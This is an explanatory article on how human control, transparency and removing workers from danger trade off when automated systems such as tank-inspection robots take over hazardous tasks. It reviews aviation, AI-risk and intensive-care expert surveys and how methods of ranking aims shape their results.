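# Human control and the replacement of people in hazardous roles by automated systems

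## What do human control, transparency and removal from danger mean?

Mines, nuclear sites, chemical plants, airlines and armed forces all run machinery that can kill people, and all have handed part of the work to automated systems, some of which use artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists in these fields want people to keep control of these systems and to be able to understand their decisions, even when a system acts faster than anyone can follow. They also want the systems to take over work that now injures and kills people. These three aims are often compatible. When they conflict, much of the dispute is about what "control" or "removal" means in the particular case.

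A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause major damage. Examples are the fans that clear methane from an underground coal mine, the ventilation that keeps radioactive dust inside a nuclear building during dismantling, and the shut-off valve that stops a storage tank from overflowing with petrol. A hazardous role is a job or task that exposes the person doing it to a serious risk of death, injury or disease. Examples from the same three places are bolting up freshly exposed roof in the mine, cutting apart contaminated pipework in an air-fed suit, and climbing into the tank to look for corrosion. A machine that takes over a hazardous role often becomes a safety-critical system itself. For example, a robot working in a petrol tank can blow it up by making a spark.

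### The storage tank

Tank inspection is a convenient case for sorting out the terms because it is a small, physical job. The steel floor of a chemical storage tank corrodes, and according to Anvo, a doctoral researcher on tank-inspection robots, an inspector can find this corrosion only from inside. So the owner first has to pump the contents into other storage and have workers clean the tank, and these workers breathe and touch the chemicals before the inspector does. Inspectioneering's *Robotics for Internal In-Service Inspection of Hazardous Fluid Storage Tanks* (2021) reports that the whole procedure can take months for a large tank. An industry note from OneStopNDT on underground fuel tanks in Bulgaria describes a second person who stands outside during the inspection, in continuous radio contact, because gas can kill the person inside. A tank inspection can involve confined spaces,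 falls from height and the cleaning of equipment. Twain Pigott, a robotics specialist at Dow Chemical, told the engineering society ASME that these three account for the largest number of injuries and deaths in his industry.

With a robot, the crew lowers a crawler through a hatch in the tank's roof, often with the liquid still inside. *Internal In-service Inspection of the floor and walls*, by Sattar, Zhao and colleagues, describes the RobTank machine, which fits through a 300 mm wide opening and works submerged. CORDIS's *Robo-inspector checks industrial tanks from inside* features TankRob, an EU-funded project in which a cable connects the crawler to a controller station away from the tank. Ultrasonic probes measure the thickness of the floor plates while a navigation system logs the robot's position. TWI's *Compact robotics platforms* presents a version in which an operator steers the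 crawler and AI algorithms identify the corrosion. Below, "the tank robot" means a tethered crawler of this kind, with an operator well clear of the tank.

### Why safety practice wants the inspector out

The hierarchy of controls is the standard order of preference for protective measures in occupational safety. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, lists five levels, with the most effective at the top. The tank examples are illustrations.

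1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source. The plant stops using the chemical and no longer needs the tank.
2. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as a less toxic liquid.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard from reaching people, for instance by ventilating the tank.
4. Administrative controls change how people work: training, entry permits, limits on time inside, the colleague with the radio.
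5. Personal protective equipment is what the inspector wears, such as breathing apparatus.

The controls are ranked in this order because the upper three levels need little human action to work. Administrative controls and protective equipment demand constant effort from workers and supervisors, and a respirator protects only someone who wears it correctly every time. Elimination comes first because it leaves no exposure at all. Safety+Health's *The Hierarchy of Controls* illustrates this with a workplace injury, asking whether the worker needed to take the sample at all.

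The tank robot could count as either elimination or an engineering control on this list. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, describes elimination as physically removing the hazard and engineering controls as isolating people from it. By that wording the robot is an engineering control, because the toxic and explosive contents are still in the tank. But the inspector who no longer enters is no more exposed to them than if they had been removed. Both readings rank the robot above permits and breathing apparatus, and it's hard to see what else depends on the classification.

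More importantly, removal is rarely complete. Someone still opens the hatch, lowers the robot, and has to get it out if it breaks down. The time people still spend in danger on such tasks after automation is the residual exposure, and during it they rely on the two lowest levels of the hierarchy. Automation can also introduce new hazards. NIOSH advises employers to compare the risks of a substitute with the original ones, and the same caution makes sense for robots. The TankRob team, for example, made certification for explosive atmospheres a key goal because their machine works in the liquid.

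In the hierarchy, measures rank higher the less they depend on people doing the right thing. Human control that consists of a person watching a machine in order to stop it in time therefore looks rather like an administrative control. The watcher still guards against failures that the engineers missed, so removing the watcher wouldn't necessarily make the machine safer. But someone trained in the hierarchy would be reluctant to make that person the only safeguard.

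### From manual work to full autonomy

Most ways of dividing a task between people and machines fall into four levels. In manual work, a person does the task on site. In remote operation, a person steers the machine directly from a safe distance. Under supervised autonomy, the machine carries out the task while a person sets goals, monitors and steps in. Under full autonomy, the machine completes its assigned mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention", according to the 2008 terminology for unmanned systems from NIST, the US standards institute.

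| Step | Where the person is | What the person decides | How long the person has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | In the tank | Everything, on the spot | No limit while all goes well; very little if gas builds up |
| Remote operation | At a control station outside | Every movement | As long as necessary, provided the robot halts when commands stop |
| Supervised autonomy | Outside, at a display | The goal, the area to cover, when to step in | From the first visible sign of trouble until the harm |
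| Full autonomy | Anywhere | The mission and its limits, beforehand | No time during the run |

NIST divides remote operation into "remote control", in which the operator watches the machine directly, and "teleoperation", in which the operator relies on feedback from sensors. Only teleoperation is possible inside a closed steel tank full of liquid, so the operator's control is limited by the information that comes up the cable. NIST also distinguishes an operator from a supervisor, so moving up the scale changes what the person does as well as how much. A supervisor can monitor several robots at once, gives mission-level directions, and assigns an operator to a robot that needs help.

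The time to act varies widely between machines on the same step. A crawler that halts on the tank floor gives its operator time to think, but the pilot of a partially autonomous drone must stay alert and be ready to take control at any time, according to RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) attribute the limit on this time to the delay between the first cue and the potential failure. If that delay is shorter than a person's reaction time, the supervisor cannot intervene before the failure.

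For this reason designers give a machine a safe state, a condition it can enter on failure without causing harm. This is often a stop. NIST defines an emergency stop as an operator's command that cuts power to all moving functions and overrides every other control, but adds that a drone may be able to use one only on the ground. A fully autonomous machine has to reach its safe state without any command. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. One case was a pair of underwater robots that inspect pier poles in place of divers. If a robot has a fault or a low battery, it returns to the surface. For the tank robot, stopping on the floor is probably safe for everyone nearby, but the crew then has to recover it.

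Other scales have more steps; Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Sheridan and Verplank, who described ten levels of automation in 1978. Newman (2020), in the aviation magazine article *Coming to Terms*, objects to having levels at all, arguing that an actor either performs a task autonomously or is supervised, so calling an aircraft "partly autonomous" is a muddle. This seems right about single tasks, but it weakens the scale less than it appears to, because a machine performs many tasks at once. The ship classification society DNV makes a similar point in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, which expects autonomy to arrive "function by function and system by system". The TWI crawler is steered remotely while software detects the flaws, so its steering and flaw detection have to be placed on the scale separately.

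### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents more often describe the same arrangements in terms of the human's role. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines use three labels, including human in the loop and human on the loop. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, gives the definition of human in the loop as a capability for human intervention "in every decision cycle of the system". The guidelines state that this is often neither possible nor desirable. For dangerous machinery, a stricter sense is more useful, in which the system acts only after a person approves. A tank robot that proposes its next stretch of floor and waits for approval has a human in the loop in this sense. This arrangement falls between remote operation, where the person initiates each movement, and supervised autonomy. Human on the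 loop is another name for supervised autonomy, in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

Human in command fits the scale badly. *Human oversight*, by datacraft, defines it as people overseeing the system and its implications and being able to decide when and how to use it. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, reserve the label for ultimate human authority, even over a system that performs autonomously. But their example, a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of risk in a clinical trial, is hard to distinguish from their example of a human in the loop, a researcher who confirms the system's choice of trial participants. It makes more sense to treat command as separate from the scale, since it can accompany any step. The plant manager who decides whether the robot goes into the tank, under which conditions,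 and whether to trust it again next year is in command whether or not anyone is steering the robot.

None of the labels guarantees control. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. To intervene, they argue, people need both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the causal influence to carry it out. An operator with a stop button lacks the understanding if the screen is blank and the influence if the cable is cut. When an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but doesn't give them the means, Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control.

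### Leaving the tank without giving up control

When the inspector leaves the tank and operates the crawler from outside, the inspector is in much less danger and still chooses every movement the machine makes. The owner might then add software that labels each floor plate sound or corroded. If nobody looks at the readings behind the labels, the operator is still just as far from the tank and still steers the crawler, but the software now makes the most important decision, whether the floor will hold.

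Conversely, a person can remain in danger even when the judgement has been automated. For example, an inspector could walk the tank floor with a handheld scanner and write down whatever verdict it displays.

Ship regulators draw this distinction explicitly. *Autonomous shipping*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sets out four degrees of ship autonomy. Degrees two and three both describe a ship controlled from another location, and differ only in whether seafarers are on board. *Autonomous Ships*, from the shipowners' association BIMCO, adds that the degrees are not a hierarchy and that a ship can operate at more than one of them during a voyage. In May 2026, IMO adopted a code for autonomous ships, which is still voluntary. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, "even if not on board the ship", according to IMO's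 *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Whether a master ashore can also control the ship in practice depends on the data link, the display and the time available.

### Three kinds of transparency

Transparency is the degree to which people can find out what a system did, why it did it, and the limits within which it works. Different people need this information at different times, and a system can supply only some of it.

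Before the job, the plant manager needs to know the robot's limits to command it without guessing: which liquids it tolerates, how much sludge stops the probes from working, how small a pit they can detect, and which parts of the floor it can't reach. These limits determine the operating envelope, the conditions and limits within which the owner approves the robot to act by itself. Gaube and colleagues include known limitations and failure modes in their template for documenting oversight.

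While the robot runs, the operator needs to see its position, whether the probes are touching the steel, and any fault. A human on the loop depends on this kind of transparency most, and needs it early enough to use it. A full explanation of how the software reached a decision would help little if reading it took longer than the time left to act.

Engineers planning repairs need to know what the robot measured and how those measurements led to a verdict. So do investigators trying to find out why a tank leaked after its floor passed a robot inspection. The small robot in Engineering News' *Robot designed for safe inspection of petrochemical storage tank* records location data for processing after the crew retrieves the robot. Without the location of each thickness reading, a repair crew can't tell which part of the floor to fix. The log also has to include the raw readings so that an investigator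 can check whether the floor was correctly judged sound.

Even with good records, people need to know a robot's limits. In the workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues report, the group on nuclear inspection robots warned that errors in the AI or the mapping software could lead to missed inspections. In the tank, a robot whose position estimate is wrong may skip a strip of floor. The live display and the log both use the same faulty estimate, so they show full coverage. The people most likely to suspect a gap are those who already knew how far the estimate can drift.

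## How do experts rank these aims?

Human control ranks above transparency in the expert studies that allow a comparison, but the evidence for this order is indirect. None of the studies let participants choose the third aim, removing people from danger. The three panels below consisted of aviation professionals, specialists in AI risk, and data scientists who build systems for intensive care. The researchers compared the data scientists' views with those of doctors and nurses. The panels judged how acceptable a scenario was, how severe a risk was, or how far to automate a task, so their scores can't be compared directly. The scores are less informative than what participants refused to give up, and why.

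### Aviation: working with AI and being replaced by it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) surveyed aviation professionals on whether they would accept AI in their work. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports 231 valid responses. Respondents had to be aviation professionals who worked with AI or were affected by it. More than three quarters had over ten years of experience. About 80% worked in technical areas of the industry and 17% for national aviation authorities. EASA sent the questionnaire to its AI community and shared it through digital channels for three weeks. The survey closed in January 2024, so the answers are nearly three years old and reflect AI as people knew it then.

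Each respondent read eight hypothetical scenarios and rated each one from 1 to 7 on comfort (feeling relaxed about the situation), trust (believing it safe and reliable) and acceptance (being able to approve it). Berlenga averaged the three ratings into one score per scenario.

| Scenario | Average score (1–7) |
|---|---|
| AI allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |
| An air traffic controller works in a team with an AI system | 4.71 |
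| AI assigns airline crew to flights, using personal data | 4.56 |
| AI starts a go-around automatically | 4.46 |
| AI recognises speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
| AI assists with aircraft maintenance | 4.36 |
| AI monitors a pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.18 |
| AI replaces the air traffic controller | Lowest of the eight; comfort alone was 3.62 |

The mean over all eight scenarios was 4.4, which is slightly positive on a scale from 1 to 7. The midpoint of that scale is 4, although Berlenga treats it as 3.5. This affects how to read the bottom of the table, where a comfort score of 3.62 would look slightly favourable against a midpoint of 3.5 but puts the average respondent on the uncomfortable side.

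The scenario with the best score, terminal allocation, has no direct link to flight safety. Among the others, the most informative comparison is between an air traffic controller working with an AI system (teaming) and the system taking over the controller's role (replacement). The lowest of the three ratings for teaming was 4.59, for trust, so comfort with teaming was at least that high, about a full point above comfort with replacement. That is a large gap in a survey where most scenario averages lie within half a point of each other.

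Respondents gave a practical reason for their discomfort with replacement. They were certain that controllers who stopped practising the job would lose the competence to do it, and so couldn't recover the situation by hand if the technology failed. This is a prediction, not a measurement of skill loss. It is also an argument about control, because controllers who can't take over no longer control the traffic, even if their job description still gives them that authority.

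### An automatic go-around that the pilot can override

In a go-around, a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. In EASA's scenario, an AI assistant trained on earlier flights continuously estimates the likelihood of a missed approach. When the estimate is about to exceed a threshold, the system sounds a warning and starts the go-around itself, but the pilot can override it. The pilot is a human on the loop, as described in the previous section, with very little time to act.

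Opinions were more divided than the average of 4.46 suggests. About 60% of those who answered were comfortable with the assistant, and 59% trusted it to be at least as safe as manual flying. But only 50% would accept it, while 34% would not and 16% had no opinion. So some people probably thought the system was safe enough but still didn't want it. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because only the acceptance question described the AI as taking over in a challenging situation.

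EASA asked the 64 people who rejected the assistant what would change their minds and what other ethical concerns they had. Berlenga sorted their written answers into 330 items, which come closest to a direct comparison of control with transparency.

- The need for human oversight accounted for 49 items, the most of any single reason, and the need for human command and control for another 12.
- Accountability, including who takes the blame after a failure, accounted for 35.
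- Explainability accounted for 21, of which 10 were about needing a deep knowledge of how the AI proceeds.
- Threats to aviation safety accounted for 18.

Control leads transparency here by 61 items to 21. Berlenga also lists transparency among the concerns about the system itself, without a separate count. At most 26 items in that category remain unexplained, so control would still lead even if all of them were about transparency. However, each item is a remark, so one respondent could supply several. The items also come only from people who had rejected the assistant. Those who accepted it may have done so because they cared less about control or because they considered the override enough control.

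Some objections were about judgement. One respondent pointed out that a pilot may exceed a single limit and still be wise to continue if there is enough margin to correct the approach, and expected an automatic system to cause more go-arounds. Another wrote that AI "can be a supplement and a relief, but it cannot replace a human", because replacing one pilot breaks the redundancy between two of the same kind. Pilots' associations have similarly argued that AI should support pilots and not replace them. They represent the people whose jobs are at stake, which is a reason to read their position with some care, but this doesn't affect whether the redundancy argument is sound.

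### Rejection and accountability in the EASA survey

Other concerns can outweigh both control and transparency. In the scenario with the second-lowest score, an airline has moved to a single pilot in the cockpit, assisted by an AI system on the ground. The system measures the pilot's heart, breathing, brain activity and eye movements to judge workload. Respondents gave their lowest rating, 3.86, to trust that the data would stay private. Those who rejected the scenario wrote most about its effects on people (181 items), such as invasion of privacy and threats to their careers, and about the use of their data (129). Human command and control came up in 29 items and human oversight in 20. One respondent said that nothing would make the scenario acceptable and that they would quit.

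Berlenga's summary gives the share of respondents who rejected at least one scenario as two thirds, but the underlying figure is 171 of 231, or 74%. Either figure can suggest more opposition than there was, because rejecting one of the eight scenarios was enough to be counted. Across all the scenarios, Berlenga counted 2,395 items. About 30% concerned the AI systems themselves, 28% their effects on people, 11% data and 6% threats to aviation safety. The first group combines human oversight with performance, operating limits and mistrust, so the totals can't be used to rank the aims.

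The survey also covered who should answer for the outcome when a person and an AI system work as a team. The largest share of responsibility, 34%, went to the organisation that deploys the system, and the smallest, 13%, to the human end user. For accountability, the shares were 39% and 6%. These figures fit a little awkwardly with the demand for human oversight. Professionals may want the final say without the blame, or they may doubt that the final say would be real and not want to answer for a system they can't effectively overrule. The survey results don't establish which explanation is right, though accountability was a common worry among those who said no in the go-around scenario, where it drew 35 remarks.

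In the eight scenarios, replacing a person with a machine does not remove anyone from danger, because controllers work in a tower or control room. The poor score for replacement is therefore weak evidence about jobs like tank inspection, where replacement could save the worker's life.

### AI risk specialists: overreliance is a common worry with a low severity score

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put a much broader question to a larger panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. Nearly half worked at universities, a quarter at other research organisations, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed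 all of them.

The panel considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). The experts did this twice, once assuming that current practice continues and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They rated only the risks on which they had relevant knowledge, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

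Assuming current practice, experts gave three risks the highest mean severity rating, 3.49 out of 5: AI with dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics among developers and states, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralization (3.47) and false information (3.44) followed. Three other risks on the list are close to the aims discussed here.

- Overreliance and unsafe use covers people who trust or depend on AI when they shouldn't. It came 20th of 24 by severity.
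- Loss of human agency and autonomy covers people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control.
- Lack of transparency or interpretability covers difficulty in understanding or explaining how an AI system decides, which makes errors hard to find and correct.

Loss of agency and lack of transparency both ranked outside the top five by severity. They also missed the top five in a separate question that let every participant choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led that vote with 26.8%, ahead of power centralization with 23.5%. Overreliance came 8th, much higher than its rank by severity.

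Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for the jump from 20th to 8th. Risks outside an expert's own field may have been more salient, or the experts may have cared about things that the severity scale didn't capture. The second explanation seems especially plausible for dangerous workplaces. The scale rates an accident that kills between 1 and 99 people as "substantial", the middle of its five levels. A mine explosion that killed fifty people would be a national disaster, but it would still rank well below the harms that determined the top of the list. A risk can therefore rank low among threats to the whole of society and still be among the most serious in a mine.

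The experts' written comments are more useful here than the ranks. One wrote that overreliance, unlike a technical failure, develops unnoticed and becomes extremely hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it. Another wrote that because generative AI is nearly accurate, people gradually come to trust it, even though it can make very big errors. A third compared AI with nuclear safety, where they said nobody cuts costs on security. This expert expected most of the harm to come from people who don't understand the limits of the systems they use. On this view, using a system safely requires knowing its limits, which is one of the kinds of transparency described earlier.

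One expert, discussing loss of agency, feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could turn them off to diagnose a problem. A ventilation system that a mine can't do without is closer to this concern than the tank robot, which an operator can stop.

A table in the supplement shows how many panelists claimed expertise in each subject, not how they ranked the subjects. Lack of transparency is first with 163 people, or 60% of the panel, followed by governance failure with 155. Loss of human agency is joint third with 127, and overreliance has 111. Researchers may specialize in a problem for reasons other than its danger. Environmental harm is last with 34 people, yet it was one of only five risks to which the experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigation.

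### How the risk study treats hazardous industries

The panel also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are to each risk, but the sectors are too broad to isolate the industries relevant here. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page on the same study, defines the sectors. It groups mining with agriculture, construction and manufacturing, and utilities with transport, warehousing and trade. It places the armed forces under national security.

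Experts rated national security among the most vulnerable sectors, alongside information and finance. They gave health care a high median rating of 4 out of 5 for overreliance, because failures of medical AI harm people immediately. The group that includes mining generally received medians of 2 or 3, and Saeri and colleagues connect such low ratings with how little AI these sectors use so far. If that is the explanation, the ratings reflect current exposure and would presumably rise as mines and factories hand more work to AI. They don't suggest that an AI failure in a mine would do little harm.

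The experts in this study assigned responsibility mainly to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, with medians of 4 to 5 out of 5 on most risks. They rated users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable and generally gave them at most moderate responsibility. Individual experts disagreed, however. One held users primarily responsible for losing their own agency, since they choose what to delegate. Another held developers responsible because their design choices determine, before any user is involved, how much autonomy people keep. For overreliance, a third blamed the firms that deploy the models, which can ignore effective safeguards and have incentives to do so.

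The study catalogues harms, so removing people from danger, which is a benefit, could not have scored well. The closest entry is increased inequality and decline in employment quality, whose definition gives automating jobs as an example of how AI causes harm. Even with pragmatic mitigation, the experts put the probability of catastrophe from this risk at 11%. A robot that replaces workers in a contaminated building could therefore add to a listed risk, while the radiation dose those workers avoid would not be counted. This is a reasonable way to catalogue risks, but it makes the catalogue unsuitable for deciding whether removing people from danger should come before human control.

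### Intensive care: how much automation for which task

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, asked a question that is nearer to what an engineer has to decide. They analysed the work in six intensive care units, partly from observations over 30 morning shifts, and identified six core tasks. Then 19 data scientists from universities and medical technology companies chose a level of automation for each task in a three-round Delphi survey. The levels were:

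1. AI can't significantly improve on what people do.
2. AI helps, but people are always needed.
3. AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable.
4. AI does the task without human input, and people serve as troubleshooters.

The data scientists chose these levels based on technical feasibility, and separately said whether AI should be used for the task, given social and ethical concerns. The researchers also interviewed 61 clinicians (25 physicians and 36 nurses) about the same tasks. The clinicians didn't rate the levels, so the percentages below come only from the data scientists.

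| Task | Preferred level | Agreement in the last round | AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 72.7% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90.1% | 92% |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 90.1% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% | 0% |

The data scientists preferred full automation for only one task, monitoring a critically ill patient, which is about as serious as hospital work gets. The table therefore doesn't show a preference for more human control wherever more is at stake. The data scientists thought people can't do this monitoring well. One argued that even experienced clinicians are overwhelmed by the amount of data and that nobody can watch all the time. The clinicians also welcomed automation here, provided it was reliable enough to be left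 alone. A nurse said that with current systems the staff still have to do the monitoring themselves, which doubles the effort and leaves less time for the patient.

For prescribing, by contrast, a physician wanted AI to supply information on drug interactions and intolerances but thought it would be too dangerous for the system to start a therapy directly. Whether a system only monitors or also acts may explain part of the pattern. A monitor that raises an alarm leaves the next decision to a person, while a system that changes a patient's medication has already made that decision. The go-around assistant also acts, which is consistent with the resistance it met.

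The two groups disagreed about using AI for diagnosis. Among the data scientists, 47% thought it shouldn't be used even if the technology allowed, citing bias, lack of transparency and damage to doctors' professional identity. The clinicians all wanted the help, provided they kept the final decision. None of them mentioned a loss of status, but they worried about standardised treatment that ignores the individual patient. So the people who would use the system were more willing to have it than many of those who might build it, as long as the users kept control.

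The agreement figures need some caution because they appear to come from 11 experts, not 19. A single expert counts as 9.1% in the results, whereas one person in a panel of 19 would be about 5.3%. If only 11 people rated the levels, support for fully automated monitoring rose from seven experts to eight between the second and third rounds. Bienefeld and colleagues counted agreement above 70% as consensus, so one expert's change of mind would have been enough to reach it.

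### Transparency as a condition for control

The hospital study is the only one of the three that covers how the aims depend on each other. Bienefeld and colleagues conclude that clinicians should hold full accountability only if they can interpret the system's results, predict its behaviour and influence it. The clinicians asked for rather little transparency by the standards of computer science, since they didn't need to understand the algorithm as long as its results made sense to them. But they insisted on deciding for themselves whether to follow the system's advice.

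Control fails here without understanding, as it does in Gaube and colleagues' account of oversight, so ranking the two is somewhat artificial. This dependence may also explain why those who rejected the automatic go-around made fewer remarks about explainability than about oversight, since a pilot who demands oversight is already asking for the information that oversight requires.

Bienefeld and colleagues use their results to give hospital managers and policy makers a decision procedure. If the AI is almost perfectly reliable and there are no ethical or social objections, they advise full automation. If it is less reliable but people can interpret its results, or if someone other than the user is accountable, they recommend one of the two middle levels. If the system is neither reliable nor interpretable and the user remains accountable, they advise that people do the task without it.

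The procedure gives human control a high but conditional rank. When a person can't supervise a system effectively, the remedy may be to withdraw either the machine or the supervisor. Withdrawing the supervisor is the most contestable part of the study, because it requires reliability "at or beyond" the human level, and somebody has to establish that first. Reliability is harder to establish for a robot dismantling one particular nuclear building than for a hospital system used with many patients, because the robot has far fewer comparable runs.

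The hospital study is also more specific about accountability than the other studies. Its data scientists and clinicians agreed that when people and AI share a task, the clinician must keep both control over the outcome and responsibility for it. Aviation professionals assigned the end user only 6% of the accountability for a shared task, and the AI risk specialists gave users at most moderate responsibility on most risks. These positions are closer than they look if clinicians expect to keep effective control and the other two groups doubt that users have it. In the hospital study, responsibility passes to another party, such as the AI provider, when full human control isn't possible.

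### Removal from danger has supporters but no score

Safety engineers tend to start from the aim that the three panels left out. The Hazards Forum, a British industrial safety body, holds that robots should be used first where they reduce risk to workers. This is a position rather than a measured preference, and it ranks uses of robots rather than the three aims. It is compatible with requiring a person to control each of those robots.

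A respondent to the EASA survey proposed introducing AI in a quite different order, starting with roles in which a failure would have minor safety effects or none. The Hazards Forum considers the danger to the person doing the job now, whereas this respondent considers the danger to everyone else if the machine does it badly. The two criteria agree for some jobs. A robot that photographs the inside of an empty, contaminated room spares a worker and can do little damage by taking a bad picture. Tank inspection easily meets the Hazards Forum's criterion but is harder to justify under the respondent's, since a missed patch of corrosion may later release the tank's contents.

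The panels raised other kinds of benefits. The intensive care clinicians hoped above all for more time. They wanted to get rid of paperwork and care for patients more closely, and one nurse feared a job that consisted of operating the AI and turning the patient once a shift. These are good reasons to automate the documentation and keep people at the bedside. But for a worker in an air-fed suit, staying close to the work causes the harm. The panels' answers don't show whether people who reject replacement in a control tower or a hospital ward would accept it for such a worker.

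The table below presents the three studies. "Came first" means the item ranked highest on the study's own question. Where a different result is most relevant to the three aims, the table includes that result too.

| Who was asked | What came first | Which aims the study left out |
|---|---|---|
| 231 aviation professionals (Berlenga) | Terminal allocation was the most acceptable scenario. Human oversight was the most frequent demand of those who rejected the automatic go-around. | Removal from danger. Transparency appears among the reasons for rejection, without a rating of its own. |
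| 272 AI risk specialists (Saeri and colleagues) | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied on severity. Overreliance was 20th on severity and 8th among top concerns. | Removal from danger. Control and transparency appear only as risks of losing them. |
| 19 data scientists, with interviews of 61 clinicians (Bienefeld and colleagues) | Human final decisions for diagnosis and prescribing, and full automation for monitoring. | Removal from danger. Transparency appears as a condition for control, without a rating of its own. |

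## How much can an expert ranking tell us?

None of the three panels ranked control, transparency and removal from danger against each other. If one did, its ranking would still depend on the method, the wording of the question and who answered. The same opinions can produce different rankings, depending on how the organisers combine them.

### Rating, ranking and repeated rounds

In a rating, each expert scores every item, for instance from 1 to 7. Ratings show how far apart two items are, but they allow ties, and experts who think everything matters tend to give everything a 6 or 7. In a ranking, each expert puts the items in order. This forces a choice but doesn't record how large the gaps are, so an expert who considers control slightly more important than transparency submits the same list as one who considers transparency almost worthless.

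A Delphi study can use either method. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, which gives a senior or forceful member less influence over the rest. Between rounds, experts may move towards the group because an argument persuaded them or because they were uncomfortable in the minority, and the final percentages look the same either way.

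Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023), in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, tested how much the choice of method matters. They randomly assigned 36 patients and clinicians in Quebec to rate or rank 41 possible priorities for heart disease care. Both groups chose the same top six, but in a different order. For example, giving patients personal information about their heart health came second in the ranking group and sixth in the rating group. Each group's seventh priority was missing from the other group's final list of 16. The groups finished with 13 and 17 people, so chance may explain some of these differences.

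The people who ranked found the task harder than those who rated, and fewer of them gave reasons for their answers in the second round (47% against 78%). Del Grande and Kaczorowski also cite two research teams who found that outcomes varied widely with the number of points on the scale and the threshold for consensus.

So a panel seems able to pick out the few most important items from a long list, but the order of those few is less certain. Control, transparency and removal from danger would probably all be among them, so a panel's ranking of these three against each other would be less certain too.

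### From pairwise comparisons to weights

A third method asks experts to compare two items at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. Suppose an expert says that control counts twice as much as transparency and three times as much as removal from danger, and that transparency counts 1.5 times as much as removal. If removal gets 1 point, transparency gets 1.5 and control gets 3, which makes 5.5 points in total. Dividing each number by 5.5 gives the weights:

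- control: 3 / 5.5 = 0.545
- transparency: 1.5 / 5.5 = 0.273
- removal from danger: 1 / 5.5 = 0.182

The three judgements are consistent because 2 × 1.5 = 3, but real answers often aren't. If the expert had called transparency three times as important as removal, control would have to be six times as important as removal, which contradicts the earlier answer of three. One common remedy is to take the geometric mean of each aim's ratios, counting 1 for its comparison with itself. This gives weights of about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14. They look as exact as the first set, but no weights could satisfy all three answers, so a careful study also reports the inconsistency.

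It is also unclear what the weights refer to. Suppose a tank owner uses the first set of weights to choose between two inspection methods, scoring each from 0 to 1 on every aim. In this invented example, an inspector inside the tank scores 1 for control, 0.5 for transparency and 0 for removal. A robot under supervised autonomy scores 0.6, 0.5 and 1. The weighted totals are 0.68 for the inspector and 0.65 for the robot, so the owner chooses the inspector.

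The expert may never have meant this. With these weights, taking the person out of the tank completely is worth a third of full control, and using the robot means giving up slightly more than that. Someone who calls control "three times as important" has probably not thought about this trade-off. It would be better to ask how much control the expert would give up to keep the inspector out of the tank.

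### What averages hide

The mean score in the EASA aviation survey was 4.4 out of 7. A group of 30 people would have that mean if 18 answered 4 and 12 answered 5, which is close to general indifference. It would also have that mean if 18 answered 6 and 12 answered 2. In the first case, a regulator might sensibly wait until people have more experience with the technology. In the second, a large minority objects, and the regulator needs to find out why.

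Respondents disagreed a great deal on some questions, but they didn't split into two camps, and in that sense Berlenga is right to conclude that there were no strongly polarised opinions. When asked how comfortable they would be with AI monitoring a pilot's body, 192 people spread almost evenly over all seven points of the scale. The most common answer was "totally comfortable", with 35 people, while 25 were "not at all comfortable". The mean was 4.22. Acceptance of AI speech recognition had a similar mean, 4.30, but 60% of people chose one of the three middle answers, compared with 41% for body monitoring, and 50 of the 192 had no opinion.

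A panel can also have no collective first choice even though every member has a clear one. Suppose three equally large groups hold these views:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | Control | Transparency | Removal |
| Accident investigators | Transparency | Removal | Control |
| Workers in the hazardous role | Removal | Control | Transparency |

The operators and the workers prefer control to transparency, the operators and the investigators prefer transparency to removal, and the investigators and the workers prefer removal to control. Each aim therefore beats one of the other two by two to one and loses to the third by the same margin.

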